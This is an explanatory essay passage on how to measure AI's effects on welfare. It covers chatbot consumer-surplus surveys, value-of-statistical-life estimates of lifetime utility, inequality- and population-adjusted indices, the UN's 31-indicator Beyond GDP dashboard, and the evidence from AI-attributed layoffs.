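| Mean valuation, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

(The paper's text also gives $2.27 for the 2025 median.) The surplus grew by almost half in eight months, as the number of users rose 17% and the mean rose 27%. American GDP is about $30 trillion a year, so the increase of $56 billion equals roughly 0.2% of it. That would be a noticeable but modest addition to a year's growth.

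Very little of this benefit appears in sales. Consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14 billion on such tools in 2025. Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), had earlier estimated the American surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for four leading companies. *What is generative AI worth?*, an online tracker by Nguyen, one of the study's economists, gives the latest figure, a surplus of $183 billion for July 2026. The average valuation fell slightly between March and July, so the growth in surplus came from new users.

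### A few people hold most of the value

The mean valuation in March 2026 was $124.50, almost eleven times the median. Half of users would have given up every chatbot for a month for less than $12, while about 12% refused even $500. If 12% of all users would refuse $500, they account for at least 0.12 × $500 = $60 of the mean, or nearly half. If every user had valued the tools at the median, the total surplus would have been about $16 billion.

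Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that how often people use the tools best predicts how much they value them. Regular users' median valuation is about $37 a month higher than infrequent users', and using AI at work adds another $9. Income has only a weak effect. The national surplus can therefore be large even if most users hardly notice the benefit.

The total also depends on the economists' $500 cap. They value access at exactly $500 for everyone who refuses that amount. If the same 12% would also refuse $1,000, doubling the cap would add $60 to the mean and raise the surplus to about $255 billion, without any change in people's lives. The economists call their cap conservative, which is reasonable, but the total still depends heavily on how a small group would respond to offers above $500, which they were never asked about.

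The usual doubts about surveys also apply. Unlike the people with tape over their cameras, nobody in this study lost access to anything, and people often answer hypothetical questions about money carelessly or strategically. Respondents came from an online panel, so they may be keener on technology than other people. People also tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. The economists argue that asking about compensation is appropriate because users already have the tools, and that any bias probably affected both waves alike, which makes the increase more trustworthy than the level. Asking about one month may bias the result downwards, since people can put off some tasks for a month but not for a year.

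### Products that people wish did not exist

A more serious problem is that each person imagines giving up the product while everyone else keeps it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, show how much this can matter. They offered more than 1,000 American college students real money to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, under different conditions:

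| Average valuation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave while others stay | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| To leave if other students also get paid to leave | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| For everyone, including oneself, to leave | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

By the standard method, TikTok is worth $55 to its average user. Yet the same users would on average pay $24 to have everyone in the study leave it. Both answers make sense if being the only person without TikTok is worse than a world with no TikTok. In Bursztyn and colleagues' equation, the standard surplus equals the value of the product's existence minus the well-being of a person who goes without it while others use it. For TikTok, 55 = −24 − (−79), so being left out is as bad for the average user as losing $79. The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out.

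The students were not a random sample, and only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation. General dislike of technology companies probably does not explain the result, because when the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, the apps kept a large positive value.

Chatbots could resemble either case. Someone who uses one to fix a spreadsheet benefits regardless of what other people do, as with a map. But a job applicant might want a large sum to give up AI for writing letters while other applicants kept it, and still prefer that no applicant had it. The Stanford survey cannot separate these motives, so its $172 billion figure would include both.

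GDP-B also shares one of GDP's problems. It adds its extra term to real GDP growth, so it still weights old goods by spending, the method that made Trammell's economy with string quartets look poorer than the one without them.

### Valuing everything at once

No survey could cover every new product, let alone cleaner air or political freedom. Trammell and Jones therefore look at how people choose between money and safety. That single choice ought to reflect all of these benefits, because the better people's lives are, the more they should be willing to pay to stay alive.

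Economists measure this with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, gives an example in which workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their risk of death. Dividing $1,000 by 1/10,000 gives a VSL of $10 million.

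The derivation also uses lifetime utility, W, and the marginal utility of spending, m. W is the satisfaction a person expects from the rest of their life, on a scale where death is zero, and m is the satisfaction from one more dollar.

An extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death costs the worker W/10,000 in expected utility. A payment of x dollars is worth m × x to them, so it makes up for the risk when m × x = W/10,000. Dividing the payment by the risk then gives:

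VSL = W/m

Rearranged, this becomes W = VSL × m. When one quantity is the product of two others, its growth rate is the sum of theirs:

growth of W = growth of VSL + growth of m

Nobody can observe m, but people's saving shows how fast it changes. A dollar that someone saves at interest rate i becomes 1 + i dollars next year. People also care a little less about satisfaction that comes later, by a discount rate ρ. If they have chosen how much to save, a dollar spent now and a dollar saved must be equally good, so today's m equals next year's m times (1 + i)/(1 + ρ). The value of an extra dollar must therefore be falling by about i − ρ a year. Otherwise people would save more, or less. Substituting this gives the result:

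growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + ρ − i

Trammell and Jones assume that savers can buy fair annuities, which pay survivors a bonus that exactly offsets the chance of dying before spending the money. Without that assumption, estimated growth is about one percentage point a year higher.

The formula needs no measure of real income. Inflation raises both the VSL in dollars and interest rates, and the two effects cancel. The method therefore avoids the price indexes and spending weights that distort real GDP. It also requires no assumptions about which products exist or how tastes change.

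In the 1960s, the American VSL grew by 11.5% a year in dollars and the interest rate averaged 5.2%. With a discount rate of 1%, lifetime utility grew by 11.5 + 1 − 5.2 = 7.3% a year, or 7.4% using unrounded figures. At that rate it doubles in under ten years.

| Period | Growth of VSL | Interest rate | Growth of lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
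| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Over the whole period, lifetime utility rises about sevenfold, or about fivefold if Trammell and Jones instead assume that the VSL grew in proportion to income. The usual method estimates utility from growth in real consumption, using a fixed rule for how quickly extra spending loses its value, and finds only about a doubling. Trammell and Jones suggest that the gap arises because new and better goods keep giving people worthwhile things to spend money on. Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the 1830s, died of an infection that about $10 worth of antibiotics could probably cure today.

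### How lifetime utility could have fallen

The individual rows of the table are harder to believe than the total. All of the gain comes before 1980. Since then, lifetime utility has supposedly fallen by about a fifth, during decades that brought the internet and longer lives. The data may partly explain this fall. The figures up to 1980 come from a study by Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn that used one method for young American men, while the 2024 figure is the $13.7 million that the Department of Transportation uses for everybody. In an earlier essay, *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell worried that little could be learned from joining the two, because different methods give such different values. Costa and Kahn's figures alone still show lifetime utility more than tripling between 1950 and 1980, even without 1940, when young men might have expected to die in the war.

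The choice of interest rate matters even more. Trammell and Jones start with the rate on Treasury bills, short-term loans to the US government. Because bills are so safe and easy to sell, investors accept a low return on them, so the baseline adds one percentage point to represent ordinary saving. Each further point takes one point off annual growth, and over 84 years that divides the total gain by about 2.3. With the VSL tied to income, the results are:

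| Interest rate used | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| 1 point higher (baseline) | 5.1 |
| 2 points higher | 2.2 |
| 3 points higher | 1.0 |
| 4 points higher | 0.4 |

A difference of four points, which is well within the range of returns on different investments, can change the result from a twelvefold improvement to a fall of more than half. Allowing for financial risk can also make the growth negative, and Trammell and Jones had not settled how to allow for it in their March 2026 slides. Their estimate is therefore better evidence that the usual estimate of a doubling could be badly wrong than that the true answer is five or seven.

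The interpretation is also uncertain, because W is the gap between life and death and would grow if death came to seem worse. Trammell and Jones acknowledge that the VSL may have risen because people lost their belief in heaven or became more eager to stay alive for others. Trammell adds that workers may have changed their minds about how dangerous some jobs were. If miners once underestimated the risks of coal and then learned of them, they would have demanded more pay even if their lives were no better. People may also have saved for disasters that never came, in which case interest rates are a poor guide to how fast m fell. Trammell takes the result as a little evidence for each of these explanations and for the one he favours, that life improved much faster than economists thought.

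The VSL can also fall while life improves. If new products made life 50% better but made an extra dollar twice as useful, the VSL would drop by a quarter (1.5/2 = 0.75).

Faster, Please! reports that Trammell and Jones hope the benefits of AI missing from GDP will show up in the value of a statistical life (VSL). The benefits might show up over several decades, but a good VSL series needs consistent data on wages and workplace deaths, and an error of one percentage point a year in the interest rate could hide a boom or make one appear that never happened. The measure is far better suited to comparisons across decades, such as 1940 with 1980, than across a few years, such as 2025 with 2027.

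### An inequality correction that mostly measures inflation

GDP-B and the VSL method both produce averages or totals, which don't show who gets the gains. *GAGI* (Kandasamy, 2026) proposes multiplying GDP per person by 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has everything. An average income of $50,000 would count as $35,000 in a country with a Gini of 0.3 and as $30,000 in one with a Gini of 0.4. Kandasamy, an independent researcher, accepts that inequality-adjusted measures are an old idea. He wants one simple enough for a government to calculate every year from public data and use as a warning during automation.

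He also divides by the consumer price index (CPI). This is a mistake because his GDP figures are in constant 2015 dollars, so he removes inflation twice. Kandasamy replies that the price index used to adjust GDP covers what a country produces, while the CPI covers what households buy, including imports. That is true, and the difference can matter a good deal when energy prices jump, but the way to allow for it is to divide income in current dollars by the CPI once.

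In one of his own scenarios, real income per person grows by 1.8% a year and prices rise by 2.5%. If inequality stays the same, people are about 20% richer after ten years, but the index falls by 7%, because (1.018/1.025)¹⁰ = 0.93. If every price and wage in a country doubled overnight, nobody would be better or worse off, but the index would halve.

Kandasamy says he has not tested the index with a single correction for inflation. His figures for the United States suggest that the choice of price index matters more than inequality, though he expects the opposite. The American Gini rose from 0.400 to 0.418, which lowers the index by 3%. Consumer prices rose by 24.6% between January 2019 and March 2026, which lowers it by about 20%. He reports that the gap between his index and GDP widened in all seven G7 countries after 2022, while investment in AI surged. Prices were also rising unusually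 fast at the start of that period, so the index would have shown a widening gap with or without AI.

Without the second division, the index would be modest but useful. It would also make explicit a value judgement about the trade-off between growth and equality. Starting from a Gini of 0.40, suppose automation raises average income by 5%. The index rises if the Gini rises to 0.42 and falls slightly if it rises to 0.43. A government may want a different trade-off. Jones and Klenow's index of well-being, for example, derives its own from an assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value. No formula of this kind can show whether the gains of the richest came from AI, taxes or house prices.

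### When more people count as progress

Dividing by population also involves a judgement. If a country keeps the same income per person but has twice as many people enjoying it, standard measures show no progress. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, calculate what happens if the extra people count. Total welfare is then the number of people times the satisfaction each gets from what they consume. To compare this with ordinary growth, the economists ask how fast consumption would have had to rise, with a constant population, to produce the same increase in welfare:

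welfare growth = v × population growth + growth in consumption per person

The weight v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. American regulators put the value of a statistical life at $7.4 million in 2006, when a middle-aged American could expect to live about 40 more years. That works out to $185,000 per year of life, while average consumption was $38,000 a year, so v was 185,000/38,000 = 4.87. A 1% increase in the number of Americans is therefore worth as much as 4.87% more consumption for each existing American. The economists assume v is lower in poorer countries.

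Across 101 countries from 1960 to 2019, consumption per person grew by 2.1% a year on average, and welfare by this measure grew by 6.2%. The ranking of countries changes a great deal:

| Growth per year, 1960–2019 | Consumption per person | Population | Average v | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1.8% | 2.1% | 3.4 | 8.6% |
| United States | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.4 | 6.5% |
| China | 3.8% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 5.8% |
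| Japan | 3.2% | 0.5% | 3.8 | 4.9% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 0.2% | 4.0 | 3.7% |

The economists apply the formula year by year, so multiplying the averages does not give the exact result. Mexico moves from the bottom 40% of countries to the top 15%, while China falls from around the 90th percentile to the middle. In Japan in the 2010s, consumption per person rose but welfare fell, because the population shrank by about 0.15% a year. For the world since 1500, the improvement is either 20-fold or about 3,700-fold, depending on the measure.

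The argument for counting people is that a per-person measure can treat a life-saving medicine as a loss. If the medicine saves poor people who earn less than average, average income falls. But adding up welfare seems to favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one that lives well, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". Adhami and colleagues do not claim that adding up welfare is the right approach. They reply only that their figures concern people who really lived between 1960 and 2019, rather than hypothetical populations.

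Their measure is weaker in valuing being born as if it were the same as living longer. The VSL shows what people who are already alive will pay to stay alive. Someone can value their remaining years highly without thinking that the world is worse for each person who is never born. If contraception lets couples have the two children they want instead of four, population grows more slowly and so does the measure, even though the parents got what they wanted. When the economists used data from six countries to test a version that includes parents' time and the satisfaction they get from their children, population's contribution shrank only modestly.

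The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The baseline average, with countries weighted by population, is 5.9% a year. Halving the American VSL reduces it to 4.4%. A different assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value raises it to 15.8%. That assumption also gives Ethiopia 30% a year for six decades, which is not a believable description of living standards there.

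### Values that prices miss

All these repairs take people's wants as given. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that measures of consumer surplus leave open how to treat preferences that people have adapted to their circumstances or that others have manipulated. They also leave out rights, relationships outside the market and ecological limits. The paper would instead judge an economy by whether people have a lasting ability to flourish, and treat surplus and output as partial signals.

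Manipulation matters especially for AI, because a chatbot can change the person who is valuing it. Suppose a translator would want to be paid $50 to work without AI for a month. After two years of relying on it, her skills have faded and she would want $400. Measured surplus has risen by $350, even though the tool may be no better. A company that deliberately made its chatbot hard to leave would also raise measured surplus. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study leaves out addiction and the loss of expertise.

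The money measures also miss risks that people don't know about. A worker who has never heard that asbestos is dangerous will not demand extra pay for handling it. Suppose a new technology had a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and the public didn't know. People's true life expectancy would fall sharply, but wages, interest rates and survey answers would stay the same, and so would every estimate economists make from them.

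Telling people about the danger would only partly help. If they believed it, they might save less and value their remaining years differently, and the VSL method could pick up some of that change. The chatbot survey still would not, because one person giving up ChatGPT for a month makes the world almost no safer. Even a frightened user therefore has no reason to ask for less money to give it up.

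## Can a dashboard of many indicators do better than one number?

Consumer surplus and the value of a statistical life both put a money value on what people gain. A dashboard reports each benefit and harm in its own unit, such as years of life for health, micrograms for pollution and share of the population for loneliness. In May 2026 a group of experts working for the United Nations proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators that every country could publish alongside GDP.

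### From the Human Development Index to the UN dashboard

The best-known alternative to GDP, the Human Development Index (HDI), is also a single number. The UN Development Programme has published it since 1990. It scores income, health and schooling from 0 to 1, then combines the three scores with equal weight. For health, a life expectancy of 20 years scores 0 and one of 85 years scores 1, so a life expectancy of 72 years scores (72 − 20)/(85 − 20) = 0.8. Marc Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, traces the equal weighting to the rule of thumb that things should be treated equally unless there is a reason to treat them unequally.

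In 2009 a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi urged governments to pay less attention to production and more to well-being and whether it can last. The commission criticised large dashboards for mixing unlike things and, in a passage that Fleurbaey quotes, for lacking the "powerful attraction of a single headline figure" that made GDP a success. It also found that builders of composite indices usually publish their weights but seldom justify the value judgements behind them. It recommended that statistical offices provide enough data for others to build several different indices.

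In 2024 the UN's member states asked for a limited number of indicators to complement GDP. In May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed 14 experts to the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, with the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig as co-chairs and Stiglitz among the members. The group published its proposal, *Counting What Counts* (2026), a year later. According to the United Nations' (2026) official account of the process, an event in October 2025 called for 15 to 20 indicators. The group proposed 31, close to half of which come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which countries already report on.

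### What the dashboard contains

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles: peace, human rights and respect for the planet | 5 | Deaths in conflict; people who felt discriminated against or harassed in the past year; greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household disposable income; healthy life expectancy; children's reading and mathematics; homicides; life satisfaction; loneliness; fine particles in city air |
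| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%; Gini index; women's hourly earnings compared with men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Stock of buildings and machines; young people not in work, education or training; people who say most others can be trusted; natural assets |

The last component treats future well-being as depending on five kinds of capital: produced, human, social, institutional and natural. If a country clears a forest to build a factory, it gains produced capital and loses natural capital, and the dashboard should show both. The indicators are still rough. The share of young people who are neither working nor studying, for example, is only a distant proxy for a population's skills and health. The expert group calls resilience "notoriously difficult to measure" and wants statisticians to develop better indicators of it.

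One of the equity indicators, the multidimensional poverty index, takes into account whether the same people have several deprivations at once, which separate averages miss. Suppose that in two countries 20% of people lack clean water and 20% lack schooling. In one country the same 20% lack both, while in the other 40% lack one of the two. A government needs to know which situation it faces, but the separate percentages are the same in both countries. Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025) propose a small set of measures that count deprivations in this way, for well-being as well as poverty.

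### Why it leaves out technology

The group's framework also includes "enablers" that help a society produce well-being, such as research, effective government and well-governed technological capacity. The group left these off the dashboard, which it restricted to outcomes to make it easier to interpret. An extra year of healthy life is good in itself, but a country could double its computing capacity without anyone living better.

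The group did not apply the rule strictly. The dashboard includes computer skills and the share of rural people living within 2 km of an all-season road, both of which matter mainly for what they make possible.

The group takes a similar view of AI. It suggests that AI may repeat the Industrial Revolution, in which many people waited decades to benefit. AI could bring much faster productivity growth, but also mass unemployment and new weapons. Since all of these could happen together, the group considers it "myopic" to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone.

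Suppose AI raised a country's output by a tenth while a fifth of its workers lost their jobs. GDP would show a boom. The dashboard would also show a jump in labour underutilisation (the unemployed plus people who want more work) and probably a rise in inequality.

Physical units have another advantage, which the group does not mention. Trammell showed that real GDP depends on the order in which people invented things as well as on what they have now. A healthy life expectancy of 70 years means the same thing whichever route an economy took. The same is true of homicide rates and clean water, so these measures are safer than GDP for comparing technology paths. Household disposable income shares GDP's problem, because statisticians need price indexes to compare it across years.

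### How the weights can reverse a ranking

When some indicators improve and others get worse, a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall. For that, someone has to combine the indicators, and sensible methods can give opposite answers. Suppose two countries have these scores out of 100:

| | Health | Income | Simple average | 40% health, 60% income | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
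| Country A | 90 | 40 | **65** | 60 | 60 |
| Country B | 64 | 60 | 62 | **61.6** | **62** |

A is ahead when health and income have equal weight, but falls behind B if health's weight drops below about 43%.

B also ranks above A with equal weights if statisticians use a geometric mean, which here is the square root of the two scores multiplied together. A's overall score is then √(90 × 40) = 60. With a simple average, one extra point of income always makes up for one lost point of health, however poor or unhealthy the country is. With a geometric mean, an extra point raises the overall score more if it is added to the lower of the two scores. In country A, one more point of income raises it as much as 90/40 = 2.25 more points of health. The UN Development Programme switched the HDI from a simple average to a geometric mean in 2010, partly so that success in one area would not fully compensate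 for failure in another.

The choice of scale can also act as a hidden weight. If the maximum score required a life expectancy of 95 years instead of 85, each extra year would add fewer points, and health would count for less in a simple average.

### Where weights come from

The expert group divides weighting methods into two families. One is data-driven and derives weights from patterns in the statistics. A common technique of this kind, principal component analysis, gives the most weight to indicators that vary together. If income and schooling are high in the same countries while air quality follows a different pattern, air quality may get little weight, however much people care about it. The group objects that such methods leave the value judgements implicit.

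Normative weights come from a judgement about what matters. The simplest are equal weights, as in the HDI. They are easy to explain, but the group calls them "essentially arbitrary". Index designers can also ask experts, policymakers or the public to set priorities. That makes the judgement explicit, but the answers depend on how the designers phrase the questions and whom they invite.

In the third approach, researchers try to find out how people value different parts of their own lives. They can ask people directly, observe their choices, or study how life satisfaction varies with factors such as income and health. If an extra year of healthy life goes with the same rise in satisfaction as an extra $2,000 of income, the index would count that year as $2,000. These weights are at least based on what people want, though preferences are hard to measure and may reflect what people have learned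 to live without.

### Two headline numbers and no agreement

The group wanted a few headline numbers to accompany the dashboard and described two possibilities. One is household disposable income adjusted for inequality. It resembles Kandasamy's Gini-adjusted GDP but starts from the money households can spend. It compares each country's inequality with a fixed reference level, the global median in some base year. The adjustment raises a country's score if it is more equal than the reference and lowers it if it is less equal.

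The group leaves the formula open. As an illustration, suppose statisticians multiply income by 1 − G, where G is the Gini index, and divide by the same expression for the reference country. If the reference is 0.36, a country with an income of $20,000 per person and a Gini of 0.44 scores:

$20,000 × 0.56/0.64 = $17,500

The other possibility is to make further deductions when health, the environment or another dimension falls below a benchmark such as the median. A further 10% deduction for poor health would lower the same country's score to $15,750. Researchers have estimated how people trade income against a longer life, but not the right deduction for most other dimensions.

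An index that only makes deductions could miss a great success. If AI-designed medicines added ten healthy years to life in a country already above the health benchmark, the score would not change unless incomes did.

Despite long discussions, the 14 members could not agree on any headline number. They suggested that the UN consider setting up a scientific committee to continue the work. Other economists have proposed candidates. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes one called gross national sustainable development, which would combine an improved version of GDP with an index of household living standards.

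### One number, several or none?

Fleurbaey, who advised the expert group, argues that decision-makers need some way of combining indicators even if nobody publishes one. A minister who consistently chooses between hospitals and roads is acting as though health and transport had particular weights. With only a dashboard, the minister invents those weights in private, while a published index lets other people challenge them. His argument doesn't apply when every indicator moves in the same direction, because no weights are needed then, but that will be rare with 31 indicators.

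There is also a political argument for a single number. In *Towards A New Compass of Progress*, Tsuyuki-Tomlinson (2026) thinks that governments often treat alternatives to GDP as secondary because there are so many and they fit together badly. A standard set agreed through the UN could be as universal as GDP, so Tsuyuki-Tomlinson considers it critically important to develop a headline index. A long list also makes it easy to choose the good news, because a government with 31 indicators can nearly always find several that improved.

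Yet Fleurbaey opposes using a single index, because people disagree about what a good society is. He would give each main school of thought its own index and derive a dashboard from each index. Suppose AI made a few owners extremely rich and a government taxed them heavily to pay everyone an income. An egalitarian index, which tracks how the worst-off are doing, would rise. A utilitarian index based on average life satisfaction would probably rise too. A libertarian index might compare what people keep after tax with what they earned in the market and give most weight to those who keep the smallest share. That index would fall, and libertarians would consider this the correct result.

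Combining indicators into one number can also hide losses that nothing should offset. The expert group warns of a "sustainability mirage", in which growing wealth conceals damage to nature. In Eastern Africa, median GDP per person rose from $509 to $846 between 2003 and 2014, while an index of biodiversity intactness fell from 73% to 68%. The group also believes that numbers cannot meaningfully represent some abuses, such as torture and extrajudicial killing.

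Fleurbaey's solution seems the best of these for judging technological change. If a country improved on all the indices, people with very different values could agree that things were going well. If only some of the indices improved, the remaining dispute would be about values, and the dashboards would show where it lay. However, four indices will always be harder to report on the evening news than one.

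### What governments have done with the proposal

Spain and Guyana began leading talks among UN members when the expert group published its report in May. Governments and other organisations sent more than 160 submissions, and a summary paper in September found opinion still split between having no headline number, a few or a single index. On 10 November 2026 the UN announced that talks were resuming under Spain and Malaysia, with consultations first and negotiations on a General Assembly resolution later. The expert group had asked governments to set up national dashboards by 2027. Tsuyuki-Tomlinson expects that the talks "may take years, rather than months".

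Some countries already collect many of the statistics a dashboard needs. At a UN event in July, the Mexican diplomat Rodolfo Reta Haddad said that his government had matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its existing statistics. He hoped the indicators would help show whether Mexico needed more development finance, which lenders often ration by income per person. Britain reports on 59 indicators of well-being, from voter turnout to greenhouse gases. Its Treasury includes guidance on well-being in the Green Book, which tells officials how to weigh the costs and benefits of a policy.

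According to the United Nations transcript, when the moderator asked for an example of success, the British diplomat Grace Wood described a change to the indicators. After the COVID-19 pandemic, officials realised they had paid too little attention to inequality, and in 2023 they gave more weight to the gender pay gap and unpaid care. Reta Haddad mentioned plans for about 20,000 football centres for young people, but linked them to listening to citizens rather than to any indicator.

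### Have dashboards changed policy?

New Zealand went furthest in public, presenting a Wellbeing Budget in 2019 built around a framework for measuring how people were living. But Mintrom noted in *New Zealand's wellbeing budget* that core spending on schools, hospitals and roads followed the usual process in that first year. The approach also depended on the party in power. Waatea News' *Beyond the Bottom Line* reports that wellbeing budgets disappeared after Labour left office in 2023.

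Australia's framework, Measuring What Matters, had less effect. An article carried by NZCity found little evidence that the government had used it and reported that the national audit office had noted the lack of any evaluation. The article blamed poor public consultation and a cost-of-living crisis that pushed well-being off the agenda.

Politicians who introduced such systems describe them more favourably. In *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026) describe their time leading Iceland and Scotland. Iceland adopted 39 well-being indicators and extended parental leave to 12 months. Scotland had an official monitor of the "wellbeing economy" and a legal framework of national goals, and it introduced a payment for poor families with children and doubled early-years education. Governments that care about families might have introduced these policies anyway. To show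 that the indicators mattered, one would need to know what similar governments did without them.

The expert group concedes that earlier attempts to go beyond GDP have had limited political influence. It thinks indicators last longer when they are part of routine government, as in the Netherlands, where parliament receives a regular well-being report, and Italy, where the government uses them in budget planning. An EU research project described in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* found obstacles including low public awareness, disputes about methods and resistance within institutions.

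Even a government that wants to use a dashboard may not learn what to do from it. The OECD's *Better policies for better lives the Kiwi way* (2019) points out that dashboards help diagnose problems but are "largely silent" on how to fix them. If loneliness rises, a minister still has to find out whether the cause is housing, working hours or chatbots, and then which remedy works.

### Old data in a fast decade

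Several of the 31 indicators arrive two to four years late on average, and some take much longer. When the expert group checked in early 2026, the latest worldwide data were these:

| Indicator | Most recent data |
|---|---|
| Children's reading and mathematics | 2023 |
| Homicides | 2023 |
| Trust in other people | 2022 |
| Healthy life expectancy | 2021 |
| Low-birthweight babies | 2020 |
| Fine particles in city air | 2019 |
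| Biodiversity intactness | 2014 |

The figures for healthy life expectancy, birthweight, air quality and biodiversity all predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, AI time horizons grow roughly a hundredfold in two years and ten-thousandfold in four.

Other indicators have large gaps. Only 18% of countries have data on whether people were satisfied with their last use of public services, and 26% on whether people feel safe walking alone after dark. About 46% measure unpaid domestic and care work, on average once every five years. Data on life satisfaction and loneliness are much more up to date, because the polling company Gallup asks about both every year in more than 140 countries. The group wants governments to run their own surveys instead of relying on a private firm, and to publish every indicator at least once a year.

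Faster statistics would solve only part of the problem. The group restricted the dashboard to outcomes, which left out most of the signals that might give early warning. If companies were about to replace many of their accountants with AI, the dashboard would show nothing until the accountants lost jobs or pay. Outcome indicators are still the right way to find out whether people were harmed, but governments would need other data to prepare. Surveys about how people use AI could supply some of it.

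Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, offers a very different dashboard in Roots of Progress' *A dashboard for progress*. He wanted to know whether technological progress was slowing down, so his nine measures are mostly physical output:

- consumption per person of metals, concrete, plastics, energy and bandwidth
- passenger-miles and freight ton-miles per person
- food calories produced per farm worker
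- the death rate, adjusted for age

None of these indicators is measured in money, so Crawford avoids arguments about inflation. He found that two of them, energy use and mortality, had stagnated in the United States. He calls the list a "half-baked idea" and admits that it ignores quality and well-being. For example, passenger-miles go up when commutes get longer. The list would also be a poor gauge of AI, because a better model can do far more with the same chips and electricity, and the text it produces takes up hardly any bandwidth.

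### Power and catastrophe

Neither dashboard directly measures who controls advanced AI. The expert group warns more generally that technology can concentrate economic and political power, and that great wealth is already turning into political influence. Its closest indicator is the wealth share of the richest 1%, which only about 30% of countries calculate from their own surveys and wealth accounts. For most of the rest, researchers estimate it with models.

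Even a perfect measure of wealth would be a weak guide to who holds power. A ruler could use AI to replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order, and gain enormous power without anyone becoming richer. Public confidence in the civil service, the dashboard's indicator for institutions, might even rise if automated offices answered letters faster.

Most of the indicators also measure only what happens within a country. A country that develops a powerful model could gain the income while the lost jobs or cyberattacks occur elsewhere, and its dashboard would look excellent. The group recommends indicators of such spillovers, possibly covering cyberactivity and open-source software, but none yet covers every country.

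The indicator closest to catastrophic risk is the number of deaths in conflict, which counts people who have already died. All 31 indicators could be improving even if a laboratory were one accident away from releasing an engineered pandemic. The group did include one cause of future harm, greenhouse gas emissions, but no comparable measure exists for AI.

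## How could the effects of AI on people's lives be tracked?

The UN group's dashboard could show loneliness or unemployment rising, but not how much of the rise was due to AI. That depends on what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. The same problem arises in judging how the Industrial Revolution affected British wages.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

An obvious shortcut is to use the reasons employers give for cutting jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks these reasons and the number of cuts announced each month. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). They attributed 28% of these cuts to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The number attributed to AI was more than 16 times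 October's, according to a Chinese news report, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

The count of job cuts that employers attribute to AI is erratic. It can rise 16-fold in a month without AI becoming 16 times better at replacing workers, because a few large companies can dominate it and because it records planned cuts. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, so some of those workers may keep their jobs for years. A rise in the count also doesn't mean that layoffs are rising overall. In the first eleven months of 2026, cuts attributed to AI rose by 160% compared with a year earlier, while total cuts fell by 41%.

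Employers also have reasons to give a misleading answer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that some companies blame AI for unrelated layoffs, a practice called "AI washing" (Rogelberg, *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*, 2026). Investors may prefer to hear about automation than about falling sales. On official forms in New York, employers seem to have the opposite incentive. The state asks companies that file notice of mass layoffs whether automation is a cause, and those that say yes must name the technology. By the end of January 2026, none of more than 160 companies had said yes, according to Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*.

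### What researchers can compare

Better evidence comes from comparing people who are similar except for their contact with AI, or from following use and outcomes over time.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | What AI does to the people in the trial | Usually short, and the rest of society keeps using AI |
| Comparing more and less exposed jobs or places over time | Whether the exposed ones changed course | Something else may have affected them |
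| Comparing users with non-users | How the two groups differ | They may have differed before using AI |
| Repeated survey | How habits, feelings and opinions change | Does not identify the cause |
| AI companies' usage records | What people actually ask AI to do | Does not show what happened to them afterwards |

A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so the groups should be alike on average in everything except the treatment. The other comparisons need an extra assumption. If employment falls by 5% in jobs exposed to AI and rises by 3% in other jobs, the difference is about 8 percentage points. That difference is AI's effect only if employment in both groups would have changed at the same rate without AI.

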